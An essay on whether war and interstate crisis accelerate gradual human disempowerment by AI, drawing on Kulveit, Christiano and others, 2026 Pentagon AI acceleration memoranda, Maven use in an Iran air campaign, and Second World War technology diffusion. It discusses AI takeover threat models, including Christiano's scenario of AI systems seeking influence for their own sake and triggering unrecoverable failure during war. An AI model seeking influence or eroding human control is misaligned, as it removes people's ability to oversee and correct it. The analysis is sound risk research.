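# Whether war and interstate crisis speed up the gradual loss of human control to AI

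## What gradual disempowerment is and how war might speed it

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over economies, states and cultures through many small replacements of people by AI, without a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) introduced the concept under that name. Earlier writing on catastrophic AI risk had mostly dealt with abrupt takeovers by one AI system or several working together. In the gradual version, companies, ministries and armies pass work to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply. Each decision looks sensible to whoever makes it, but after enough of them the people nominally in charge can no longer steer the outcome.

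War might speed up gradual disempowerment. A government that fears defeat has strong reasons to adopt any AI system that works and little time to check it. The process could finish before anyone notices trouble and pulls back, which people might have years to do in peacetime. Whether this is right depends on how the argument for gradual disempowerment works, because war matters to some parts of it much more than others.

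### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues observe that large social systems, for all their failures, mostly produce things people want. They attribute this partly to explicit control, which people exert by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, but more to implicit control, which comes from the systems' dependence on people. An economy or a state cannot run without human work and thought, so its leaders have to keep enough people fed, schooled and willing to cooperate, whatever else they might prefer.

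They give the example of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because they are paid, and consumers can buy it because they earn money from work too. They report that payments for labor in the United States have stayed near 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and that consumer spending is around 70 percent. Because people both do the work and buy the products, the economy tends to serve them even though nobody designed it to. This is easy to overlook because every society so far has worked this way.

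If AI comes to do most of this work, money will no longer flow mainly to workers, and the implicit mechanism will disappear. The explicit one will weaken too, because strikes put little pressure on employers who can replace workers with AI, and boycotts put little pressure on companies when consumers account for a small part of demand. Kulveit and colleagues add that markets and governments already reward some things that harm people, and that AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people have.

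They also expect trouble in one system to spread to the others. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. This eases the economic problem, but citizens now depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Companies that gain from replacing people will also spend some of the gain on shaping law and opinion. This is their reply to the objection that people would notice the process and stop it. They add that people might notice little for a long time. In the milder outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, people stay well off and GDP climbs while their influence over decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get land, energy and other necessities.

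The argument is conceptual, and its weak point is how much it relies on people's usefulness to the state. Governments spend heavily on people who neither work nor fight, especially pensioners, because pensioners vote. A defender could answer that those votes count in a state that still needs everyone else, and that nobody has seen how long voting rights last once a state needs hardly anyone. This may be correct, but no historical case settles it.

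### The state, and the pull of rivalry

Kulveit and colleagues' account of the state matters most for the question of war. They discuss three things that tie a government to its citizens, one of which is tax. A government funded by taxing what its people earn has to look after their productivity. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar revenues, as an existing example of governments that need their citizens less and answer to them less.

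Another is the security apparatus, meaning police, intelligence services and armed forces. People staff it, so a government cannot antagonize them too far without risking a coup or a refusal to defend it, and individual officers can decline an order. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall the best-known case of such discretion. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, whose job was to pass the warning up, judged it a false alarm. The satellites had misread sunlight reflected on clouds. Automation removes the person who might do this. It also gives a government better surveillance and stronger means against protest, and so weakens revolution as a last resort. (How far the need for mass armies widened political rights in the first place is a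 separate historical dispute.)

The third tie is law. People write, interpret and enforce it, with some discretion at each step. If AI takes over much of the drafting and judging, citizens may face rules they cannot follow without AI help.

Kulveit and colleagues put geopolitical competition first among the incentives for governments to let these ties go, ahead of administrative efficiency and the appeal of AI officials who form no power bases of their own. Countries that rely on people for defense, economic development or regulation may fall behind countries that give more power to AI, and the advantages of moving first press states to adopt AI early and aggressively. The same competition undermines the remedies, because if some countries hold back to protect human influence, the strongest economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence.

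That passage is short and concerns competition in general, without working through what happens when competition turns into fighting. Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, come closer. They argue that military leaders who compare human-controlled systems with faster and possibly cheaper AI ones will conclude that the AI should replace the operators, and that refusing may look irresponsible. Operations would then grow too complex for anyone to oversee meaningfully. They warn that the loss of control could go undetected until people have already ceded authority. They propose that each country insist that its adversaries keep people in command. Theirs is a position paper, which reasons from incentives and does not document a case of this happening in any military.

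### How fast is gradual?

Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how long gradual disempowerment would take, although the literature can give the impression that it takes decades. They note that economies, cultures and states have changed radically within years before. The forecast dates in their paper come from a quotation from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who saw a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that ends in extinction. He placed four fifths of that chance between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050.

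One of their figures also shows a simplified model in which the fraction of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Anyone relying on wages as a warning sign would get no warning during the early part of the handover.

The best-known forerunner of the argument is *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which institutions pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as reported crime or paper wealth, until human reasoning can no longer compete with the AI systems pursuing those measures. Christiano thought the problems would be worse if AI progress is fast and was frightened "even if we have several years", so "slow" here does not mean decades.

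Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes many smaller harms, from manipulation to economic disruption, that wear down a society's resilience until a triggering event brings a collapse. She defines the process by its causes, without giving a number of years. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, quotes Krook's 2025 account as forecasting a "slow and irrevocable decline" of human autonomy, a phrase that also gives no figure for the speed.

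*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) does give a timescale. It describes human economic agency becoming vestigial "within decades" and democracy keeping its form but losing its substance over thirty-year horizons. The earlier work by Kulveit and Christiano doesn't give a timescale of decades, so it is a mistake to attribute the claim to them.

Researchers have no agreed estimate of how long gradual disempowerment would take in peacetime, so they cannot show how much war would shorten it. They can compare how long a particular function, such as spotting targets, defending a network or processing claims, takes to pass to AI in wartime and in peacetime.

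"Gradual" describes the manner of the loss more than its speed. Kasirzadeh contrasts her own account with what she calls the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, ends humanity or its prospects. A gradual process compressed into three years of war would still differ from that, because no AI system need deceive anyone or disobey an order. Ministers, commanders and managers would hand over control because they had incentives to do so, and testing AI systems for deception would not reveal the problem.

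War might also trigger the final loss of control. In Kasirzadeh's account, a weakened society is especially exposed to outside stress, and war is an obvious candidate. Christiano is more direct. In the second half of his essay, some AI systems have learned to seek influence for its own sake, and he expects an unrecoverable failure to come during a period of heightened vulnerability. His first example is "a conflict between states". A local shock sets off one automated failure after another, and war does this damage because societies already depend on AI. This could be true even if war did nothing to bring that dependence about sooner, so it is separate from the claim that war speeds up the earlier stage, when dependence is still building.

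### The missing resistance

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the gradual accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues are unlikely to come true as written. He says both include only feedback loops that reinforce the risk and leave out negative feedback, which slows or reverses a process, so they depict a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

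He expects opposition to AI because earlier technologies met it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Resistance to AI has already begun, including hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and American screenwriters' bargaining over its use. He imagines societies splitting into "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and radicals whom it has displaced. He also thinks a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is improbable because different political systems would adopt AI at different speeds. But he allows that events could largely follow the gradual accounts for years before unrest erupts, seemingly from nowhere.

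The objection is fair but a little too strong. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, and argue that an automated security apparatus could predict and suppress it. They also list interventions and think some could work. Christiano, whom Jedlička does not analyze, includes resistance in his story from the start. Populists push for reform, and some states "put on the brakes", but those states then fall behind economically and militarily. So the disagreement is mainly about whether resistance can last in a country that competes with others where it failed.

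War is both the most violent form of social conflict, which Jedlička says accounts of gradual disempowerment neglect, and the most severe form of the competition that Christiano says defeats attempts to slow the handover of control to AI. It is therefore a hard test of whether conflict or competition has the stronger effect. If conflict mainly works as negative feedback, wars should interrupt handovers, discredit systems that fail and lead people to refuse further handovers. If competition dominates, wars should speed up handovers and make refusal look disloyal.

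Jedlička's examples lean toward the second possibility. The American Civil War and the Union's victory, he writes, sped the adoption of one railway gauge in place of more than twenty incompatible ones. The Manhattan Project helped to create a lasting alliance of science, industry and the military. The machine-breakers, by his account, often had only a short-lived direct effect. He chose these examples to make a different point, and adopting a common railway gauge is not a loss of human control. Still, they suggest that conflict is part of gradual disempowerment but does not necessarily slow it. The conflict he expects is between groups within a society, and a war between states may well reduce it.

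### Four links and two clocks

The claim that war speeds gradual disempowerment combines four claims. War speeds the adoption of AI. It hides problems from the people who might otherwise notice them. It destroys fallback capacity, meaning the people, skills, equipment and procedures that let a function continue without its AI systems. And it uses up slack, meaning the spare time, staff, money and attention that let an organization check and correct itself. Any of these could be true without the others, and a good case for the first is no evidence for the rest.

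A handover is the transfer of a task or decision from people to an AI system, whether or not a person still formally approves the result. The person often stays in place for a while. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which is mostly about individual users of language models, also argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. Two durations connect war to gradual disempowerment. Handover time is how long a function takes to go from little use of AI to the point where people can no longer easily take it back. Correction time is how long it takes to notice a problem, decide to act, and restore human or alternative control.

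Correction works only if correction time is shorter than handover time. Writing *H* for handover time, and *n*, *d* and *r* for the time spent noticing, deciding and restoring, the condition is

*n* + *d* + *r* < *H*

The chain predicts that faster adoption shrinks *H*, while hidden problems lengthen *n*, lost slack lengthens *d* because a staff with no spare hours postpones the review, and lost fallback capacity lengthens *r*. The prediction could fail on either side of the inequality, for instance if combat exposed bad systems so quickly that *n* fell further than *H* did.

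Even when the condition holds, correction may fail. The inequality measures both times from the same starting point, but a fault that appears only when a handover is nearly complete leaves people much less than *H* to respond. People also have not necessarily lost control for good once a function passes the point of easy return. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) limits permanent disempowerment to cases where people lose meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules and the authority behind them. An air force that cannot plan a week's strikes without its software has a serious problem, but its government can still pay to retrain planners. For war to bring about gradual disempowerment, many civilian and military functions would have to pass the point of easy return and stay past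 it after the fighting stopped.

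## How emergency rules and wartime demand shorten adoption: the United States since 2026

Before an army or ministry can use a working AI model routinely, officials have to choose a vendor, sign a contract, certify that the software is safe to run on a government network, open up the data it needs, test it, train its users, and settle what the law and the vendor's terms permit. In peacetime, these steps take up much of the time needed to hand work over to AI. They also give people an opportunity to raise doubts, so a rule that shortens the steps may remove some chances to notice a problem.

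The United States is a useful case because in January 2026 its defense department listed the delays it wanted to remove, and within months it was fighting a large air war against Iran.

### Wartime rules before the war

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, set out its AI Acceleration Strategy in a January 9 memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth. He told officials to approach risk "as if we were at war", and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning systems that do not fully do what people intend. He set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, including rules on testing, security approval, contracting and hiring. He also told the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release,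 and made this a primary criterion for buying models.

Other orders in the memorandum address specific delays. Officials who refuse the AI office's requests for data must justify the refusal to an under secretary within seven days. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", so a vendor's usage policy can no longer rule out uses the law permits. Hegseth also ordered every part of the department to use special hiring and pay authorities.

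The AI office is to measure how much people use each system and what it contributes, and continued funding will largely depend on those measures. Military exercises that do not meaningfully include AI face a budget review. Commanders who would rather leave a task to people now have a financial reason to reconsider, whether or not AI does it better.

On June 5 President Trump followed with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), usually called Memorandum 11, which covers the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces. Its four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance that systems are reliable and controllable, and accountability. Trump ordered agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay" and to revise their buying procedures within 120 days. He also told them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly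 act against the policy, an order that grew out of the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. He gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, fault Trump's Memorandum 11 for requiring agencies to deploy new models within a month. That rule is in Hegseth's January memorandum, and Memorandum 11 has no such deadline. The timetable better supports their broader complaint that adoption runs ahead of testing. Trump gave officials 120 days both to write standard testing methods and to speed up buying, so both tasks were due in early October, nine months after Hegseth's 30-day rule.

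Neither memorandum mentions Iran. Both present competition with rivals as reason enough to hurry, and Hegseth issued his before the air war began. This complicates the claim that war speeds up the handover to AI, because the emergency rules came first and the war could then add demand. That order fits the argument of Kulveit and colleagues that rivalry alone pushes states to adopt AI early.

### Maven during the air war

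American military staffs use the Maven Smart System to combine satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports, identify possible targets and plan operations. The contractor Palantir built it out of Project Maven, an earlier effort to pick out objects in drone footage. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* gives a Pentagon spokesperson's figures for its use during Operation Epic Fury, the 38-day air campaign against Iran. Month on month, unclassified use rose 38 percent and classified use 89 percent. Peak daily use of tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, rose 4,425 percent and at one point reached about 20 billion a day.

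The token figure is the most striking, but it is probably the least useful for judging how many people took up the system. An analyst who sets an AI agent to read a thousand reports uses far more tokens than ten analysts who each ask one question. The starting point was also low. If 20 billion tokens was the new peak, the old one was about 440 million. Breaking Defense estimates that a heavy individual user can use a quarter of a million tokens a day, so fewer than 2,000 such users, in a department of three million, could have produced the old peak.

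The rise in classified use is better evidence, because staffs do most of their war planning on classified networks. It was more than twice the rise in unclassified use, as one would expect if the war drew people to the system. But Breaking Defense does not specify whether "usage" means accounts, sessions or hours, so the figures could reflect existing users working longer days.

The software was also changing. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that Maven relied mainly on computer vision, an older and narrower kind of AI, until it recently added language models such as Anthropic's Claude. Developers release new versions of these models every few months, and Hegseth's 30-day rule is meant to bring each one in quickly. A planner in the first month of the war may therefore have had both more work and a better tool than a month earlier, and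 a monthly comparison cannot separate their effects. Comparing commands that fought Iran with commands that did not, on the same software, would help, but the published figures are totals.

The months since the campaign do not offer a clean comparison either, because the United States had not returned to peace. In late September, speakers on ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* counted two aircraft carriers, about sixteen destroyers and thousands of troops still committed against Iran. Maven's growth after the bombing therefore doesn't show that the war mattered little. That month, a Pentagon official put the number of Maven users at more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Maven had by then replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, according to Stanley, the department's AI chief (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The Marine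 Corps, which had limited Maven to selected units on one classified network, has since opened it to every command, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*.

Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the other commands, is more direct evidence that the war created demand. During the campaign it put data scientists and engineers on its operations floor beside uniformed staff, apparently for the first time. Operators brought them problems, and the engineers had 24 hours to produce a first working tool. They built about 33 tools in two weeks, all running in Maven, and about half are still in use. One summarizes the previous day's aircraft and cargo movements for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four or five people hours. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) cautions that this account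 rests on one official's interview with one outlet.

If the account is right, war shortened several delays at once. Users wrote the requirements themselves, the tools ran on a platform that staff already had, and testing took place on the job. People still rejected tools they did not need, dropping about half of them. The summary tool is a small handover of the kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A few people no longer spend their mornings compiling the information by hand, though nobody lost any authority.

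### What a faster rate would save

A simple model helps to show how much such acceleration could matter. Many technologies spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last holdouts join. The logistic curve is the standard version. If *s* is the share of units that use a tool at time *t*, then

*s*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

where *k* is the growth rate and *m* is the moment when half the units have adopted. The time *T* that it takes to go from share *a* to share *b* is

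*T* = [ln(*b*/(1 − *b*)) − ln(*a*/(1 − *a*))] / *k*

If adoption follows a logistic curve with a growth rate of 0.22 a year, it takes about 20 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent and about 10 years to rise from 10 to 50 percent. If a war triples the growth rate, these times fall to about 6.7 and 3.3 years.

The rate of 0.22 is an assumption, but the Pentagon's peacetime record makes a slow rate believable. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, recalls that the Army took twelve years, from 2013 to 2025, to replace its fitness test. The Replicator Initiative, which the Biden administration started in 2023, was supposed to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but it had delivered only hundreds by its deadline in August 2025.

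Tripling the rate of adoption makes less difference if the increase is brief. Each year at triple speed brings as much adoption as three ordinary years, so it moves later adoption forward by two years. A three-year war that starts with adoption at 10 percent would leave it at about 45 percent, against 18 percent without the war, and adoption would reach 90 percent six years earlier. A 38-day campaign at triple speed would move later adoption forward by 76 days. A short war therefore matters mainly if the faster rate continues after it ends, and neither Hegseth's memorandum nor Trump's has an end date.

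The curve also assumes that everyone eventually adopts, and it counts a unit that uses Maven to summarize messages the same as one that can no longer plan without it. Only the second would find it hard to go back, so handover could take much longer than adoption, or less time if the organization drops its old way of working early.

### What the waivers did not remove

Considerable evidence suggests that the new rules sped up adoption less than Hegseth intended. He had named seven "pace-setting projects", from drone swarms to AI agents for battle planning, and given them six months to demonstrate something to their users. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the July deadline had passed without the demonstrations and that the department had not commented on the projects' status. Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but he and Kane favor faster adoption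 and criticize the Pentagon partly for obstructing it.

Security approval has barely sped up. Software needs an "authority to operate", which certifies that it is safe for a government network and can take 12 to 18 months to get. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Yet in a mid-2026 survey that Kane and Chaudhry cite, no department decision-maker reported an approval in under six months. One service's approval is supposed to carry over to the others, but they often repeat the whole review. In September, Stanley still described waits of up to 18 months, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), though he said the department had cut the time to select a vendor from months to fewer than ten days. Companies can now pitch with short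 videos instead of long written proposals. A new model that arrives inside an approved platform may avoid part of the wait, which might help explain why Maven use grew so fast despite slow approvals.

Many of the remaining delays come from shortages. The Barrier Removal Board can waive paperwork, but it cannot supply engineers with security clearances, which take most of a year to obtain. Pentagon computing facilities need 6 to 18 months for accreditation, and classified or complex ones can take more than two years. Kane and Chaudhry also report too few contracting officers who know how to pay for software by use rather than at a fixed price. The workforce that buys and approves AI still works at a peacetime pace, and it has shrunk. The department lost roughly 8 percent of its civilian staff in 2025, Steckler notes, and the remaining staff have to replace the lost knowledge.

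Testing has suffered most. Federal law requires field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions, and the Board cannot waive them. But the Pentagon cut the office that oversees these tests in May 2025, well before the war. Steckler puts the cut at nearly 74 percent of staff, while Kane and Chaudhry put it at roughly half. Kane and Chaudhry also report that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. Congress also ordered a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI models and a committee to oversee them, but the Pentagon had missed all three deadlines by August.

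This affects the balance between handover time and correction time. If checks on the system shrink while getting clearances and computing facilities is still slow, the department may lose scrutiny without gaining much speed. Kane and Chaudhry think this could even slow adoption, because operators who do not know how a model fails will learn to distrust it and work around it. This seems plausible for a tool that makes visible mistakes, but operators have less reason to distrust one whose errors nobody measures. The latest public accuracy results for Maven date from 2024.

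### Whether a bigger war would do more

Steckler, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucratic processes, political obstacles, industrial challenges, testing, integration into units, and the human decisions that slow each mission. His example is the autonomous drone, which is a harder case than software such as Maven because it requires building a working aircraft.

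He expects the barriers to stay high in peacetime "or even a limited war", but to mostly fall in a total war with a country like China. His best evidence is Ukraine, where testing and approving an unmanned system took one to two years before 2022 and now takes as little as two weeks. The drones are cheap enough to throw away, and one soldier told him, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." On this view, the Iran campaign is a weak test because the United States was never fighting for survival.

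But he does not think total war would remove every barrier. An industry cannot replace Chinese batteries and motors overnight, and soldiers need training and doctrine before they can use new equipment. Ukraine was at war for its existence when the United States agreed in May 2023 to send it F-16s, which other air forces had flown for decades. Top pilots started training soon afterward, but the first jets arrived only in August 2024 and took months more to have much effect.

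Combat can also make people more cautious. A defense official told Steckler that during the 2024 fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. In Steckler's own branch, the Army, units left their Shadow reconnaissance drones behind on combat deployments because they had more reliable aircraft, although officers had reported for years in peacetime that the Shadow program was a success. An unreliable tool can put people under fire in immediate danger, and they may see an untested update as riskier than the old version.

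A small company won a contract in the summer of 2025 for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from an Iranian design, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. The program behind the contract began in 2022, so the war can have sped up only the last stage.

Lindsay makes a more fundamental objection in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, written when ChatGPT was new. He argues that commercial AI succeeds because companies have plentiful data, many chances to train their systems, and courts and contracts that keep conditions fairly stable. War is rare, confusing and lawless by comparison, and the enemy changes its behavior on purpose. Success in commerce is therefore a poor guide to performance in combat, however urgent the demand. Lindsay adds that automation seldom just replaces people, because it also creates work for others who have to build, repair and interpret the new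 systems.

His main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for an automated shield against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought no one could write the software, which would have to work the first time against weapons whose characteristics nobody could know in advance. He argued that military software became reliable through repairs in the field, and programmers sometimes flew out to Navy ships by helicopter to make them. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

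The evidence from 2026 partly supports Lindsay. The engineers on Transportation Command's floor did much the same job as Parnas's programmers, and the tools worked, as far as anyone knows, because those people were there to fix them. But the war lasted long enough for them to make the repairs, and the department adopted AI widely despite the conditions that Lindsay thinks hinder it. Lindsay also expects armed forces to use AI mostly where conditions are orderly, and to make their procedures more orderly to suit it. An air campaign planned from headquarters fits that description because it relies on databases, standard forms and daily briefings. If he is right, wartime handovers to AI should go fastest in staff work and supply, and slowest in combat.

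## How fast the Second World War spread new technology

Steckler's claim that total war removes most barriers to new technology needs a larger test than a 38-day air campaign. The American mobilization for the Second World War is the best-documented case, because the armed forces counted almost everything the factories made and economists have studied those records many times.

### Aircraft: mostly existing designs

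The table gives the number of new military planes that American factories delivered each year.

| Year | Planes | Multiple of the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | about 2,100 | |
| 1940 | 6,028 | 2.8 |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 3.2 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2.5 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 1.8 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 1.1 |

The figures from 1940 on are Army Air Forces counts, reproduced in ibiblio's *Aircraft and Equipment*. They include some Canadian planes that the United States paid for. The counts start in January 1940, so the 1939 figure is a commonly cited one from another source. *World War II*, an industry history on the GlobalSecurity site, puts 1939 output at "fewer than 6,000", probably because it counts civilian planes too.

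Monthly plane deliveries grew fastest before the United States entered the war. They rose from 255 in January 1940 to 2,464 in December 1941, doubling about every seven months. From then until the peak of 9,086 in March 1944, they doubled about every fourteen months. Fear of war started the acceleration, as with Hegseth's memorandum. Britain and France had placed large orders, and President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes in May 1940, after the German breakthrough in France. Two prominent economists, Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets, thought the United States lacked the capacity to build that many.

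But most of the production came later. The economic historian Alexander Field points out in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025) that only one in twelve of the planes the country built between 1940 and the end of the war was finished before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Barely 5 percent of the period's defense spending had taken place by then. The planes also became larger. Trainers fell from 45 percent of deliveries in 1940 to 8 percent in 1944, while deliveries of heavy bombers rose from 61 to 15,173.

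American aircraft factories mostly built existing designs during the war. The two main heavy bombers, the B-17 and the B-24, had both flown by the end of 1939, and factories later delivered more than 30,000 of them. The B-29, which the Army commissioned in 1940, was a new design. Factories delivered three in 1942, 92 in 1943 and 1,161 in 1944. Jets came even later, and only 181 of the 100,554 fighters that American factories delivered by August 1945 were P-59s and P-80s, the Army's first jets.

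Even copying a proven design took years, because someone had to build the factory. North American Aviation broke ground on a bomber plant in Kansas City in March 1941. The plant delivered 435 B-25s in 1942 and reached its peak annual output of 3,012 in 1944. Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan delivered 24 B-24s in 1942 and 3,991 in 1944.

### Penicillin, radar and synthetic rubber

Penicillin took the longest to develop. Alexander Fleming noticed in London in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but he could not purify the substance responsible. A team at Oxford under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain used it to cure infected mice in May 1940 and treated their first patient in February 1941. That summer Florey took the problem to the United States, where a government farm laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, found ways to grow far more of the mold. Companies also had to invent a way to ferment it in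 deep tanks, because at first it grew only in shallow layers. Pfizer opened a large plant in Brooklyn in March 1944, and the Allies had enough of the drug to treat their wounded in Normandy in June. It took twelve years to get from Fleming's discovery to a useful drug, mostly in peacetime and with little work done on it, but only a little over three years of war to get from the first patient to mass supply.

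Radar was further along when the war began. Several countries had detected aircraft by radio in the 1930s, and Britain had a chain of coastal stations working by September 1939. The wartime invention was the cavity magnetron, which produced microwaves powerful enough for small, precise radar sets. John Randall and Harry Boot built the first at Birmingham in February 1940. A British mission took one to the United States that September, and by the end of the year American scientists had opened the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to develop it. The laboratory's best-known gun-aiming radar, the SCR-584, was first used in combat in Italy in early 1944, about four years after the first magnetron was built. That was the shortest time from laboratory to combat of the three.

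The main problem with synthetic rubber was making enough of it. German chemists had developed a rubber suitable for tires by the early 1930s, and German factories were making it before the war. By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all of America's supply of natural rubber. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* notes that many people had foreseen this, and that the country could have stockpiled rubber, grown guayule (a desert shrub that contains it) or made it synthetically. In 1941 the government had ordered only small synthetic plants. After Pearl Harbor it paid for a whole industry, and output of general-purpose synthetic rubber rose from a few hundred tons in 1941 to several hundred thousand in 1944. In the meantime the shortage reduced industrial productivity and hurt the armed forces.

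In all three cases the basic discovery came before the United States entered the war, and for penicillin and rubber it came before the war began. The war most shortened the stage between a working sample and mass supply, which took two to four years. This stage is the relevant one for AI in 2026, since the armed forces are mostly adopting models that companies have already built.

### Orders, materials and research contracts

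Three government measures were mainly responsible for the rapid spread of new technology. The first removed the financial risk of expanding production. Under most aircraft contracts, the government repaid a company's audited costs and added a fixed fee for each plane, so companies could expand without worrying that peace would leave them with unsold bombers. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) reports that the law held markups to 4 percent by the end of the war, and that most aircraft makers earned thinner margins during the war than before or after it. The government also owned many of the new plants. By Field's figures, government factories and equipment added 8 percent to manufacturers' own capital in 1941 and 50 percent in 1944.

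The military also changed how it bought planes. Before the war, companies built most planes to the detailed specifications of the service that ordered them. During the war, the Army Air Forces agreed to buy standard models and customize them afterward at separate modification centers, so a request for a different gun or radio did not have to stop the assembly line.

Control of materials took longer to get right. Officials at first gave contractors priority ratings, but they issued so many high ratings that these no longer guaranteed steel. Field describes 1942 as a year of shortages and hoarding, in which plants repeatedly stopped and started. Roosevelt had set up the War Production Board that January, and it halted civilian car production in February. In 1943 the board switched to allocating quantities of steel, copper and aluminum. Each military service received a share and divided it among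 its contractors, which kept orders for planes within the available supply of metal.

Roosevelt created a defense research committee in June 1940 under the engineer Vannevar Bush, and expanded it in 1941 into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Until then, the federal government had funded little research outside agriculture, and many academics distrusted public money. The OSRD signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat 2023) calculates that at the height of the war the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents. The OSRD's central laboratories, including one at MIT, put researchers in direct contact with manufacturers and military users. Transportation Command did much the same on a small scale in 2026, when it moved engineers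 onto its operations floor.

### Did the pressure make industry better?

Economists agree that output soared during the war, but they disagree about whether the war made industry more productive (able to get more output from the same labor and capital) and whether any gain lasted.

The traditional evidence was the learning curve, meaning that the more planes a factory had built, the fewer hours it needed for the next one. Ilzetzki shows that this evidence is weak, because the government sent orders to the factories it expected to perform well. In his data, the production lines that had built the most were already more productive a year earlier. In *Discussion*, a commentary on an early version of the study, Chodorow-Reich (2021) notes that causality can run in every direction here and that very tight labor markets are rare, which leaves few other cases for comparison.

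Ilzetzki's solution was to find orders that did not depend on a factory's own merits. He digitized monthly reports covering 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, then sorted the models into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and trainers. He predicted each production line's orders from the output of all the other lines making the same type. He argues that strategy decided how many fighters the country needed, regardless of which companies were good at making them. In August 1943, for instance, the Air Forces lost 60 of 376 bombers on a mission to Schweinfurt, beyond the range of their escorts. The loss, which fighter factories had done nothing to cause, strengthened the view that bombers needed fighter protection.

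He finds that a 1 percent increase in demand raised a line's productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. In plants that had been running closest to capacity when the war began, productivity grew 60 to 100 percent more after the same increase in demand than in plants with spare capacity. Managers who had no idle machines to put to use had to change how they worked, by moving from nearly handmade production to assembly lines, sending work to subcontractors and trying to keep workers from quitting or staying home. He calls this "learning by necessity".

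The design compares production lines, so it does not measure the productivity of manufacturing as a whole. It also assumes that the busy plants did not differ in some other way that helped them adapt, such as better management. Ilzetzki tests several alternative explanations, but statistical controls cannot completely rule out such differences.

Field looks at all of manufacturing and reaches a gloomier answer. He avoids the war years, when the government controlled prices and bought much of the output, and compares 1941 with 1948. If *g* stands for annual growth, his calculation is

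*g*(productivity) = *g*(output) − 0.3 × *g*(capital) − 0.7 × *g*(labor)

Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that productivity fell by 1.4 percent a year over that period, after rising by about 3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941. He estimates a steeper fall of 3.7 percent a year between 1941 and 1944, but regards the wartime figures as less certain. He blames the sudden switch to unfamiliar products, made worse by shortages and by officials who gave efficiency a much lower priority than delivery.

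The estimated fall in productivity depends partly on how one counts the government's factories, some of which were of little use in peacetime. On Field's figures, capital grew by 6.75 percent a year, and government plants account for about 2.9 points of that. Even if those plants are left out entirely, productivity still fell by roughly half a percent a year.

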